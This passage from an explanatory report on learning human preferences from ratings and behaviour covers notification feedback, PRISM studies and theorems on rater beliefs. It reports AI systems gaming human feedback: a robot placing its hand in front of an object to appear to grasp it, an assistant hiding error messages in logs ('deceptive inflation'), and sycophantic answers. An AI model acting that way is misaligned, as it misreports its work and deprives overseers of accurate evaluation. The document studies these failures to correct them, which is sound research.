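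If users replied to 2% of all notifications but to only 0.4% of those they wanted to see less often, a reply would raise the probability that the user valued the notification from 0.5 to 0.9.

This version failed on the real data. It gave negative probabilities for most behaviours, and the researchers replaced these with zero. A probability comes out negative whenever a behaviour is more than twice as common among the unwanted notifications as overall. The researchers found that this happens partly because people often open a notification to see what it is before deciding that they don't want more like it, which they considered an important reason. Their full model therefore allows clicking and opening to make people more likely to choose "See less often", whatever the value of the notification. It also accounts for some actions being possible only after others.

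| Behaviour | Independent behaviours | Full model without the link to "See less often" | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking the notification | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watching a video | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Following a link | 0 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replying | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |

Milli and colleagues fitted the model to three days of interactions with these notifications, covering millions of users. The model also learned from combinations of behaviours. A long session in the app was strong evidence of value (0.906) if the user had opened the notification from the phone's home screen, but weak evidence (0.641) if they had clicked on it inside the app, where they might have stayed anyway.

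The order of these numbers is more trustworthy than their size. To fit the model, the researchers assumed that notifications sent at random had no value to anyone and that half of the notifications chosen by an algorithm had value. They judged the results mainly by whether the order made sense, and left it to later work to compare them with surveys of what users value. The choice of anchor matters even more, because every other inference depends on it. The researchers rejected the favorite button as an anchor because people also use it to save a tweet for later or to end a conversation.

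### What distorts each kind of evidence

Developers could collect evidence from several sources besides clicks on an explicit button. The second likelihood would have to model the response process specific to each source.

Choices with real stakes give people a reason to take care, but they test a reported preference only if the outcome bears on that preference. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people decide how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another participant and some with nobody. They rated the chatbot's advice far higher than the human advice, by about 0.9 standard deviations, but average donations were similar in the three groups (£25.80, £28.30 and £30.40). The ratings could still be right, because the two kinds of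 adviser suggested nearly the same amount when they suggested one, so people could have followed either while truly preferring the chatbot's company or explanations. Testing the ratings would have required a choice that depended on the quality of the advice, such as paying to talk to one adviser again.

Payments reflect wealth as well as desire, since $10 is a bigger sacrifice for a poor person than for a rich one. Time and attention depend on the page layout. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used a website to record where people looked and moved the mouse as they read answers from language models. Adding these data raised the accuracy of predicted preferences from 55% to 64%. But people read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one, and the mouse followed their eyes closely only when an answer was long enough to need scrolling.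 If a model doesn't account for layout, these effects could be misinterpreted as interest.

Feedback buttons have a different problem, because most users never press them. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) separates the quality of the answers from users' tendency to react. Suppose a chatbot gets as many thumbs down as thumbs up, but dissatisfied users are three times as likely to click. Then 75% of its answers are satisfactory, although only 50% of the clicks are thumbs up.

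Corrections are informative because people usually make them when they care about the result. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) treats pushing a robot's arm aside, or switching the robot off, as a choice from a set of options that includes doing nothing. The modeller has to guess what that set was. Somebody who lets a mistake pass may approve of it, may not have noticed it, or may not have thought it worth correcting.

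Milli also considers people who give in to temptation. The restrictions they place on themselves can reveal what they would have wanted beforehand, which what they consume can't. For example, a person who asks for a menu without dessert reveals a preference that wouldn't be clear from their orders off the full menu. This works only for people who foresee the temptation, like the sophisticated walker who goes around the donut shop.

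Later regret can reveal that an earlier report of satisfaction was mistaken. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with the chatbot Claude, including some in which users sent personal messages that it had written for them. A few users later said things like "it wasn't me". Such conversations got fewer thumbs up than average. But conversations that merely risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Most of these users never expressed regret, perhaps because they never learned that their beliefs were false. The researchers could detect regret only when users voiced it in the same conversation.

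Some behaviour may be biased in the same way as the ratings. In experiments with 1,604 people, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that those who received flattering answers about their personal disputes rated the answers higher, were more willing to return for more, and were less willing to repair the relationship. If people act on these intentions, their return visits will match the ratings, but the modeller still won't know whether flattery serves what users want.

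### Ratings and behaviour in conversations with AI

Recent studies of language models use parts of the joint model, but often leave out the part that would reveal reporting errors. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* infers one hidden value from both ratings and paired comparisons, with a separate noise level for each. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) does something similar and adds a term for each judge's severity. Both methods can compare two kinds of report, but neither kind comes from outside the evaluation. Chang and colleagues recorded other behaviour, but they trained their model to predict people's stated preferences from it, an approach that treats those reports as correct.

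For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 participants from the PRISM dataset back after two years. Each person talked to four models side by side, then rated and ranked them and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. The researchers could compare these answers with behavior, because they also recorded which model people wrote to first and how much they typed to each.

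People's ratings and the amounts they said they would pay picked out the same favorite model 72.3% of the time. Their explicit judgments and their behavior agreed on a favorite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. The agreement between ratings and payments is limited evidence that the ratings were accurate, because the payments were hypothetical and people stated them in the same session, so one habit could have shaped both. The lower agreement with behavior does not prove that the ratings were wrong, since people may type more to a model because they enjoy it or because it keeps misunderstanding them.

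Response length may cause errors in the judgements. When people chose between opening responses, each extra 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being chosen by 1.57. Longer responses may be more useful, so a modeller would need other evidence to find out how much of this preference is a reporting error.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used the original PRISM data to compare what 1,396 people said mattered to them with how they rated 29,347 responses. The ratings were linked to length, formatting and refusal phrases, which the survey had not asked about, at least as strongly as to the researchers' text measures of the qualities it did ask about.

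The mismatch depended partly on the measurements, so it does not by itself show that people do not know what they want. People who said that a quality mattered to them did not prefer responses that scored higher on the text measure of it, but they did prefer responses from models that other participants had perceived as strong on it. A joint model that used a poor measure of "factual" or "helpful" could therefore find a reporting error where there was none. Concrete requests were also informative, since people who asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation.

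Participants differed consistently in how much they rewarded length and several other features, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate these differences well. Personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of everyone together. An intermediate model requires more estimates for each person because it separates desires from errors. With so few observations, researchers would have to assume that most of those errors are alike across people, or ask each person many more questions.

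## What if people are mistaken about the thing they are rating?

People can use a rating scale correctly and still give a misleading answer because they misunderstand what they are rating. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the one in which it came closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

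Suppose raters approve of a robot's behavior because they think it grasped a ball, when it only put its hand in front of the ball. A direct model treats their approval as a response to what the robot actually did, so it learns that they like a hand in front of a ball. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) suggest treating the approval as a response to what the raters thought the robot did. If the modeller knows the raters believed they saw a grasp, their approval is good evidence that they value grasping, and developers can then reward real grasps.

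The response process therefore needs one more step, in which the rater forms a belief about what happened. Evidence from other behaviour can't replace this step if the same false belief distorts that behaviour too.

OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth. This was easy because the developers could see what the raters had got wrong.

### Hidden errors and unwanted detail

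Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF does when raters see only part of what happened. They assume that a rater who sees an observation, such as a log file, gives each possible course of events a probability. The rater then judges the observation by its average value under those probabilities:

believed value = sum of (believed probability of each course of events × its value to the rater)

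Choices between two observations follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with believed values in place of true ones.

In their main example, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. The user sees only a log. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages, and the user slightly dislikes having errors hidden. With a penalty of one point for hiding an error, the values are:

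| What happened after the driver was installed | Value to the user | What the log shows about CUDA |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | Success |
| Assistant did not try to install CUDA | 1 | Nothing |
| CUDA failed, error visible | −4 | Error |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | Nothing |

When the log shows nothing about CUDA, the user has to guess why. If they think a hidden failure (worth −5) is as likely as no attempt (worth 1), the log's believed value is the average, −2. A visible error is worth −4, so the user prefers the log that hides the failure. They would prefer the visible error only if they were more than 83% sure that the log was hiding a failure.

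Suppose the installation works half the time. An assistant that reports errors is worth 3.5 points on average, and looks worth 3.5 to people reading its logs. An assistant that discards errors is worth only 3, but looks worth 4.5. RLHF will therefore favor discarding errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the AI's behaviour leads people to overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best policy, and looks better to them as a result. The definition does not require intent.

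Too much suspicion causes a different failure. In another example, the assistant installs the programming language Python, worth 1 point, and may then try to add NumPy, a package for numerical work. NumPy is worth 5 more points if the installation works and costs 1 point if it fails. By default, the log mentions NumPy only if there is an error. The assistant can also print a long report that proves the installation worked, but the user finds it annoying, which costs another point. If the installation works half the time, the three options compare as follows, where t is the probability the user gives to success when the log doesn't mention NumPy:

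| Assistant's policy | True average value | Average believed value |
|---|---|---|
| Install NumPy with the default log | 3 | 0.5 + 2.5t |
| Install NumPy with the long report | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Skip NumPy | 1 | 1 + 5t |

The default log is the best option, but it never looks best. Skipping NumPy always produces the silent log, while trying to install it sometimes produces an error instead. If t is above 30%, skipping looks best, which is deceptive inflation again. If t is below 30%, the long report looks best. Lang and colleagues call this second result *overjustification*, because the AI makes people underestimate it less at the expense of what they want. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

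They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF selects a policy that isn't really the best and the best policy doesn't look best to the raters. The reason is simple arithmetic. On average,

believed value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

If a policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, people must overestimate it more than they overestimate the best policy, underestimate it less, or both. An increase in overestimation that makes the policy look better is called deceptive inflation. A reduction in underestimation that comes with a lower true value is called overjustification.

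The proof assumes that developers have unlimited comparisons, that raters are noisily rational, and that the same events always produce the same observation. Real raters do not average over every possible course of events. Lang and colleagues consider their assumptions optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad, but we can't tell from the theorem how often either failure occurs in commercial systems.

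### When known beliefs are enough

Suppose the modeller knows exactly what each rater believes on seeing each log. With unlimited comparisons, the modeller can work out the believed value of every log, up to a constant added to all of them. Each believed value is an average over the events the rater thinks may have happened, so the modeller must then work backwards from these averages to the values of the events themselves.

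This works in the NumPy example. A log that doesn't mention NumPy mixes the value of skipping it with the value of installing it successfully, but the modeller can learn from other logs how much Python is worth on its own, subtract that part from the mixture, and recover the value of NumPy.

In the CUDA example, even a perfect description of the user's beliefs is not enough to infer their preferences. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. If the user considers both equally likely, the modeller can infer from their choices only that the two kinds of success are worth 11 points on average. Each is actually worth 11 points, but values of 1 for an ordinary success and 21 for a success with error messages switched off would fit the choices equally well. An AI trained on those incorrect values would switch off error messages.

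Lang and colleagues define *ambiguity* as the set of changes to the values that would leave every choice probability the same. If there is no ambiguity, the choices determine the values of all courses of events up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy. More comparisons of the same kind can't remove ambiguity. In one of their constructed cases, some values that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF, which ignores the rater's false beliefs.

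The researchers tested the correction with simulated users in four versions of the two software examples. Ordinary RLHF never found the best action. RLHF with the users' beliefs built in found it in three of the four versions, although the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback was still ambiguous. In the other version, the assistant kept hiding errors.

Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the modeller's description of people's beliefs causes only a limited error in the inferred values. The limit is proportional to the error in the description, but it can be large when quite different values would produce almost the same feedback.

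### Features instead of complete histories

Nobody who looks at a log with thousands of lines assigns a probability to everything that might have happened on the computer. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of *features*, the high-level properties that a rater cares about, such as whether the robot grasped the ball. Each event has a true strength for each feature, and the rater has a belief about that strength. The value of an event and the rater's feedback are then two sums with the same weights:

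true value = sum of (true strength of each feature × how much the rater likes it)

feedback = sum of (believed strength of each feature × how much the rater likes it)

Suppose a rater cares only about grasps and jerky movements. In one clip, the robot jerks twice and stops in front of the ball, but the rater believes it has grasped the ball and gives the clip 8 points. In another, the rater sees three jerks and no grasp, and gives it −3. The modeller can infer from the second clip that each jerk is worth −1, and then from the first that a grasp is worth 10, because 10 − 2 = 8. Since the robot never grasped the ball, the first clip was really worth −2, not 8.

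The rater was wrong about the first clip, but their answer was as useful as a correct one because the modeller knew what the rater believed. It matters more that the rater's beliefs vary enough from clip to clip. If every clip had seemed to show either a grasp with two jerks or no grasp and no jerks, the modeller could have learned only that a grasp plus two jerks is worth 8. The grasp might be worth 10 and each jerk −1, or the grasp 4 and each jerk 2. A robot trained on the second pair of values would jerk as much as possible.

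Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when no such ambiguity remains. They prove that a model is complete if one can get every combination of features that could really occur by adding and subtracting combinations the rater has believed to be present.

So far, this assumes that the modeller knows which features the rater uses, but no list of those features exists for real people. Lang and Forré show that a different list can also work if the resulting model *covers* the true one. This means that, for any preferences the rater might have, some weighting of the model's features reproduces both the true values and the rater's feedback. For instance, a model might have no feature for grasping but have one for fingers closing around the ball and another for the ball moving with the hand. It covers the rater's model if a fixed weighted sum of its features always matches the rater's idea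 of a grasp. The match has to hold both for what happened and for what the rater believed happened, even when the rater was wrong.

Lang and Forré prove that a model that is complete and covers the true one recovers the correct values. Adding thousands of features makes a model more likely to cover whatever the rater cares about, but harder to make complete, because the modeller then has to estimate thousands of weights from the same feedback.

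Lang and Forré suggest getting a large supply of features from foundation models, which are large models already trained on broad data. These models' internal activations represent many properties of a text or an image. Interpretability researchers have used *sparse autoencoders*, a kind of neural network, to translate these activations into features that people can understand, and the translation is linear, as the covering theorem requires. Developers could adapt a foundation model so that some of its activations represent what the rater believes and others represent what really happened. They would fit weights on the first set to predict the rater's feedback, then apply the same weights to the second set to score the AI's behaviour.

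Lang and Forré present this as a preliminary proposal and leave the experiments to future work. One difficulty is that the foundation model has to reproduce the rater's mistakes. If it estimated depth more accurately than the rater, it would represent the hand in front of the ball and attribute the praise to that position, which is the original error. The model also has to represent what actually happened, including events the rater missed.

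### Beliefs about what the AI can do

Raters may see everything that happened and still be wrong about what the AI will do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, illustrate this with two clips of a self-driving car, one where it takes a short road along the edge of a cliff and one where it takes a longer road far from the edge. A rater who thinks the car will always drive perfectly may prefer the short road. But if training produces a car that only roughly imitates the clip, it may drive off the cliff, either on the stretch of road shown in the clip or after the clip ends.

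Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people two rules for comparing clips, neither of which depends on how the rater expects the agent to act after the clip. One counts only the points within the clip, and the other assumes the best possible play afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues propose a model in which raters judge each action by how well things would go if the agent they imagine took over from there.

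Suppose a risky move leads to a position where the AI will either win a point or lose one, while a safe move is worth nothing. A rater who expects the AI to win 80% of the time values the risky move at 0.6, and one who expects it to win 30% of the time values the move at −0.4. If both choose by noisy rationality with a reliability of 5, the first will pick the risky move about 95% of the time and the second about 12%. Both raters want the same thing, but under a model in which they both expect perfect play, only a dislike of winning or a taste for safe moves could explain the second rater's choices.

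Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect real people's preferences. They used priming, a simple intervention, to change what participants believed about an agent's abilities, and the participants' preferences changed by a statistically significant amount. This supports including the belief in a model of raters, although significance alone doesn't show how much the belief matters in ordinary annotation work.

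They also argue that raters should hold whatever belief leads them to give the answers that would train the best possible agent. If raters could give unlimited answers without error and the agent could learn any behaviour, they should assume perfect play. With limited data, noisy answers or a weak agent, that assumption may be harmful. In simulations, agents usually performed best when raters' beliefs were closest to the ideal, and assuming perfect play often led to worse results.

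The paper's theorem applies to a small, fully specified environment in which raters compare pairs of single actions. Suppose a rater is mistaken about how well things will go after one action in one situation, and their estimate differs from the ideal by δ. The theorem gives an upper bound, in terms of δ, on how much worse the trained agent will perform on average. Dandekar and colleagues then discuss errors about several actions. Such a bound is harder to apply to a chatbot, which has too many possible situations and replies to list.

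Developers also could not calculate δ, because it depends on the ideal belief, which Dandekar and colleagues use only as a theoretical reference point. Finding that belief may require knowing exactly how the environment works and how the agent learns. Dandekar and colleagues suggest bringing raters' beliefs closer to the agent's real abilities, but the agent's abilities after training depend partly on answers the raters have not yet given.

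### Finding out what raters believed

All these corrections require the designer to know something that the ratings don't contain. Lang and colleagues note that beliefs can differ between people, so one description may not fit all raters. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that designers have to specify the possible beliefs by hand, and that such lists don't carry over to open-ended tasks. Lang and Forré's proposal might avoid the hand-written list, but developers would still need a way to check that a foundation model had captured what raters believed.

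Developers can sometimes reduce their reliance on a belief model by giving raters more information, as OpenAI did with the white lines. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap ratings based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on everything that happened. They also suggest letting raters question the AI about what it did, but this requires a way to find out what the AI represents as true and translate it into terms people understand.

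Designers could also try to infer people's beliefs and desires together from their choices. Dandekar and colleagues cite Gong and Zhang (2020), who do this for beliefs about how an environment works. But a rater who praises a hand in front of a ball might want a grasp and think they saw one, or might simply like the hand there, and the praise alone doesn't show which.

Developers could instead ask raters what they believe. A rater who had just watched the robot could easily have answered "Did it pick up the ball?", and a "yes" would have exposed the mistake. This works when the belief is conscious and the developer already suspects what might be wrong. It is harder to ask the software user how likely it is that an installation failed when the log shows no errors. The question may make them more suspicious, and Dandekar and colleagues found that changing people's beliefs can change their preferences.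 A user who didn't know that an assistant could discard error messages also had no such probability in mind when they rated the log, so any number they gave afterwards would be a new judgement.

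## Can an error be told apart from a desire?

An intermediate model splits each answer into a desire and the habits that distort it, but many splits can produce the same answers. Two lines of algebra can show this for a survey.

### One set of ratings, many desires

Leave out random noise, so that a rating is y = f(d), where d is the strength of a desire and f is the person's response curve. Take any function g that has an inverse, g⁻¹, which undoes it. Stretch the desires with g, and give the person a new curve that undoes the stretching before applying the old one:

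d′ = g(d) and f′(x) = f(g⁻¹(x))

f′(d′) = f(g⁻¹(g(d))) = f(d) = y

The stretched desires and the compensating curve produce exactly the same ratings as the originals. Noise doesn't help separate them, since both versions add it to the same number.

The woman who rated outcomes A, B and C at 10, 40 and 100 therefore fits all of these descriptions, and countless others:

| Description | Value of A, B and C to her | Response curve |
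|---|---|---|
| She compresses large differences | 1, 10 and 1,000 | 10 + 30·log₁₀(value) |
| She uses the scale evenly | 10, 40 and 100 | value |
| She uses the scale upside down | −10, −40 and −100 | −value |

Her ratings are consistent with the last description, in which she most dreads the outcome she rates highest, though hardly anyone would believe it.

Inferring compression from her gambles requires assuming that she weighs chances accurately. She preferred a 2% chance of C to B for certain, but not a 0.5% chance. Even if C is worth only 2.5 times as much as B, those choices make sense as long as she treats a 2% chance as if it were more than 40% and a 0.5% chance as if it were less than 40%. People do tend to overweight small probabilities, though rarely by anything like this much. A researcher could check by asking whether she would also pay $40 for a 2% chance of $100. But that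 test assumes something about how much she values money, so it moves the problem to another part of the model.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this result. They divide a person into two parts. The *reward*, R, gives a number to every action in every situation, and stands for what the person wants. The *planner*, p, turns the reward into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Together they produce a *policy*, π, which is a complete list of what the person would do in every possible situation:

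p(R) = π

To make the observer's job as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. Watching the person for longer would then add nothing. Even so, any reward at all fits the policy if the observer pairs it with a suitable planner. These are some of the pairs:

| What the person wants (R) | How the person acts on it (p) |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since every action is worth zero | Carries out the policy regardless of the reward |
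| To do exactly what they do, since each action they take is worth 1 and every other action 0 | Always picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly what they do, since each action they take is worth −1 and every other action 0 | Always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| The opposite of what they really want | Does what the real planner would do if given the opposite reward |

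The last row follows from a double negative. Let −p be the planner that flips the sign of any reward and then acts as p would, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Given the reward −R, it flips the sign back and produces the real policy:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A reversed reward is dangerous because an AI that maximized it would bring about whatever the person least wants. Changing only the reward's scale would leave the best actions the same.

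### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward generates the policy for any pair that fits, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But the first three pairs in the table need only the policy and a few extra instructions, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The reversed pair needs only two more minus signs than the real one.

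One could question several of the argument's premises. It assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as flipping a sign are short. Somebody could invent a language in which the real pair has a one-character program, but they would have to know the real pair first. The argument also assumes that planners and rewards can take any form, and that the observer has no information about how the brain produces behaviour.

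Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the real pair is much more complicated than the first three in the table. The real pair would have to specify people's errors in detail, including why random numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If they are wrong, simplicity might not favor those three pairs, but the reversed pair would still be about as simple as the real one.

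Measuring simplicity differently doesn't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, and find that the same kinds of pairs still score well. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complicated would exclude the first three pairs, but they expect other absurd pairs would pass.

All the pairs make identical predictions, even about situations nobody has observed. A developer could therefore perfectly predict everything a person will do and say, including their survey answers, and still not know which parts of that behaviour are mistakes.

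### Two buyers of chocolate

*Anchoring* occurs when an irrelevant number influences a judgement. In *Anchoring vs taste*, Armstrong describes two imaginary agents who behave identically, although anchoring is a bias in one and a preference in the other.

Each agent watches a film scene and then states how much it would pay for a bar of chocolate. In one version of the scene, a character wonders what to pay for the bar and spins a wheel, which lands on either £0.01 or £100. Both agents offer £1 after the low number and £3 after the high one. In another version, a character eats the bar and reveals whether it contains nuts. Both agents offer £1 for a bar without nuts and £3 for a bar with them.

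The agents differ internally. Each has a *modeller*, which picks out the important facts, and an *assessor*, which sets the price. The assessor also sees the film, so a scene can affect the price even when the modeller leaves it out. The first agent's modeller passes the assessor information about the nuts but not the wheel, and the second agent's does the reverse.

Armstrong then assumes that facts the modeller leaves out have no bearing on what the agent wants. It follows that the first agent likes nuts and has an anchoring bias. It also follows that the second agent likes paying prices close to the number on the wheel, and that its response to nuts is a bias. Armstrong accepts both conclusions but points out that the second agent is clearly not human.

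In *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, Armstrong (2021) shows how quickly such explanations multiply. A person bids for chocolate in an auction where the best strategy is to bid one's true valuation. The announcer mentions a random number and then describes the chocolate as "sweet" (milk) or "sour" (dark). The person bids more after a high number, and more for milk chocolate. The number could bias the bids, or the person could enjoy naming a price close to it. The person could prefer milk chocolate, or could prefer dark chocolate but bid more for milk because the pleasant word "sweet" either biases the bids or makes the milk chocolate more enjoyable. Two explanations for the number and three for the chocolate give six combinations, all consistent with the same bids.

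A psychologist would probably suggest another experiment, such as letting the bidder choose the number. A bidder who enjoys naming prices near the number should choose a low one, to get that enjoyment and pay less. A bidder with a bias might choose the price they already had in mind, or pick at random if they were unaware of any effect. Choosing the price they had in mind would not prove a bias, however, because an unbiased bidder would do the same if they enjoyed naming their own valuation when asked for a number. Armstrong argues that this second taste seems far-fetched only because we already know a lot about people, such as that they want money and are fairly good at pursuing it. An AI that learned only from behaviour would lack that knowledge unless somebody supplied it.

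### Supplying the missing assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of knowledge a *normative assumption*, because it concerns what counts as an error and can't be learned from behaviour alone. Despite their theorem, they hope that a few such assumptions would let an AI infer the rest from data.

Most methods for correcting survey answers already rely on assumptions about what people want and how they act on it. The researcher with the gambles assumed that people who understand a bet want the highest expected value. Milli and colleagues assumed that nobody clicks "See less often" on a notification they value. Both assumptions sound reasonable, and both exclude the reversed desires. Choosing an assumption is harder when people disagree about what is reasonable. *Three anchorings* compares a buyer who pays more after hearing a high number, a buyer who pays more to a polite seller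 than to a rude one, and a buyer who pays more for delicious chocolate than for disgusting chocolate. Almost everyone would call the first a bias and the last a preference, but they might disagree about the polite seller. The behaviour has the same form in all three cases, because each buyer changes their price in response to a single changed detail.

*Normative assumptions* argues that asking people which of their own responses are errors doesn't help, because if their statements about their values are unreliable, so are their statements about which of those to trust. Someone might say "I am not racist" and then add, just as unreliably, that they were telling the truth. Having other people judge the responses would replace one person's biases with another's.

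A more promising source is the way people understand one another. In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong observes that nearly everyone would think a person who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is probably angry. People seem to use similar mental processes to interpret themselves and others. Armstrong therefore proposes treating one person's judgement of what another wants, and of how rational they are, as evidence of both. Developers could collect many such judgements and train an AI on them.

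This would rule out the reversed planner, but it helps less with the errors that matter for surveys. People who all compress the top of a rating scale will see nothing odd in one another's ratings. The friends of the woman who gave her sandwich shop four stars would probably have given it four too. Researchers needed experiments to discover compression, and Armstrong and Mindermann take the recent discovery of many biases as a sign that people have a poor intuitive grasp of them. People also disagree about what is rational. In Slovic and Tversky (1974), participants disagreed about which choices were rational in a famous puzzle involving gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

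A reader with the username Veedrac objected to the whole approach, arguing that people objectively have preferences, for example for a happy life over one of pure agony, and that anyone who denied this would be wrong about the world. Veedrac was no more troubled that different formulas can represent those preferences than that a temperature can have different numbers on different scales. Armstrong replies in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that attributing preferences to someone is an interpretation, which feels like a plain fact because humans all make it in the same way. An AI without that instinct could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational. Even if Veedrac is right that preferences are facts, the AI would have to find them somewhere other than in behaviour, most obviously in the brain.

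### Looking inside the mind

Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who holds three kings and two tens. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely. But he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money, having calculated that her cards are probably better. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, having judged from his confidence that he will. The two desires are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

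One version of Alice's program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Reading the program would settle the question only if variables with names like "chance of winning" mean what their names suggest, and a brain has no such names.

*Learning human preferences* develops this difficulty. Suppose an observer has a complete diagram of a mind, with several connected modules but no labels. The observer could label one module "beliefs" and another "preferences", or swap the labels, without changing the diagram. Further assumptions narrow the choice. For instance, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs when new information arrives. If a few such rules are enough, an AI could sort out the rest. If beliefs, preferences and biases are too entangled in the brain, even many examples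 might not be enough. A reader raised another possibility, that no module corresponds to preferences at all because they exist only in how onlookers interpret the system. (Steiner holds a related view about human values.)

Mellers and Birnbaum disagree with Parducci over whether context changes only people's ratings or also their enjoyment. A more accurate formula for the ratings would not settle the disagreement.

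Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose basing the planner on *resource rationality*. This is the idea that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort, and that many apparent biases result from the shortcuts they take. Acting out of habit, for instance, saves the effort of planning. A model built on this assumption would predict more mistakes in quick decisions and give more weight to decisions that people had thought about for longer. It would also assign a low probability to someone skilfully pursuing the opposite of what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this may avoid the problem that defeats simplicity. The assumption is still normative, though, because it presumes that people are trying to get what they want. It also doesn't obviously rule out someone who enjoys naming prices close to random numbers.

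### Letting people decide what counts as a bias

Another proposal, in *Learning (meta-)preferences*, is to count an influence on someone's choices as a bias only if that person regards it as one. Examples could include a craving that a smoker wishes to be free of, or a prejudice that someone doesn't want to have.

General rules about good decisions have exceptions. In a well-known joke, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie instead of blueberry, learns that there is also cherry, and says "In that case I'll have the blueberry pie." Most people would want to avoid such choices, so they might endorse a rule that adding an option they don't take should never change their decision. But a polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake breaks this rule when someone adds an even larger one. The guest would probably defend the choice and reject the rule in this case.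 The proposal handles this by adding a level of preferences about when to follow the rule.

People won't ask to correct a habit they are unaware of, but a developer could point it out. The woman with the restaurant app might reject her ratings once she saw that they placed two sandwiches above the best dinner of her life. But her response would be another report, and it could depend on how the developer worded the question. An AI that chose the questions could steer people towards endorsing whatever suited it. The proposal suggests inferring what people wanted during the past year, since the AI can't change their past behaviour. It concedes that the danger returns if the AI has to work out what they would have endorsed if asked. The experiments on choice blindness are another reason to be cautious about relying on what people endorse.

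### Learning errors from tasks with known goals

If researchers know a person's goals in some tasks, they can learn how that person errs and use this to infer the person's goals in other tasks. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea with simulated people who moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares had positive or negative rewards. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly. Others gave in to nearby temptations, took detours to avoid them, looked only a few steps ahead, underestimated the risk of slipping, or overestimated it. Each of these six types also had a version that made random mistakes, for a total of twelve.

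Shah and colleagues tested two methods of inferring rewards. The first trained a neural network on 7,000 examples with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. The second, which had no known rewards to learn from, began with a network that imitated a perfect planner, then adjusted its estimates of the rewards and of the errors together. They scored each method by planning perfectly for the rewards it had inferred and measuring how much real reward the resulting plans earned.

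| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learn the errors from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Start from perfect planning, then learn errors and rewards together | 86.4% |
| Assume only random mistakes | 79.7% |
| Assume no mistakes | 67.0% |
| Learn errors and rewards together with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The last row is a practical example of the result Armstrong and Mindermann proved. Without a starting assumption, the network recovered almost nothing useful about the rewards but predicted behaviour very well. For the simulated person who planned perfectly, it correctly predicted 72.4% of moves in new grids with the same rewards. The method that started by assuming perfect planning predicted 63.6%, although it recovered far more of the reward.

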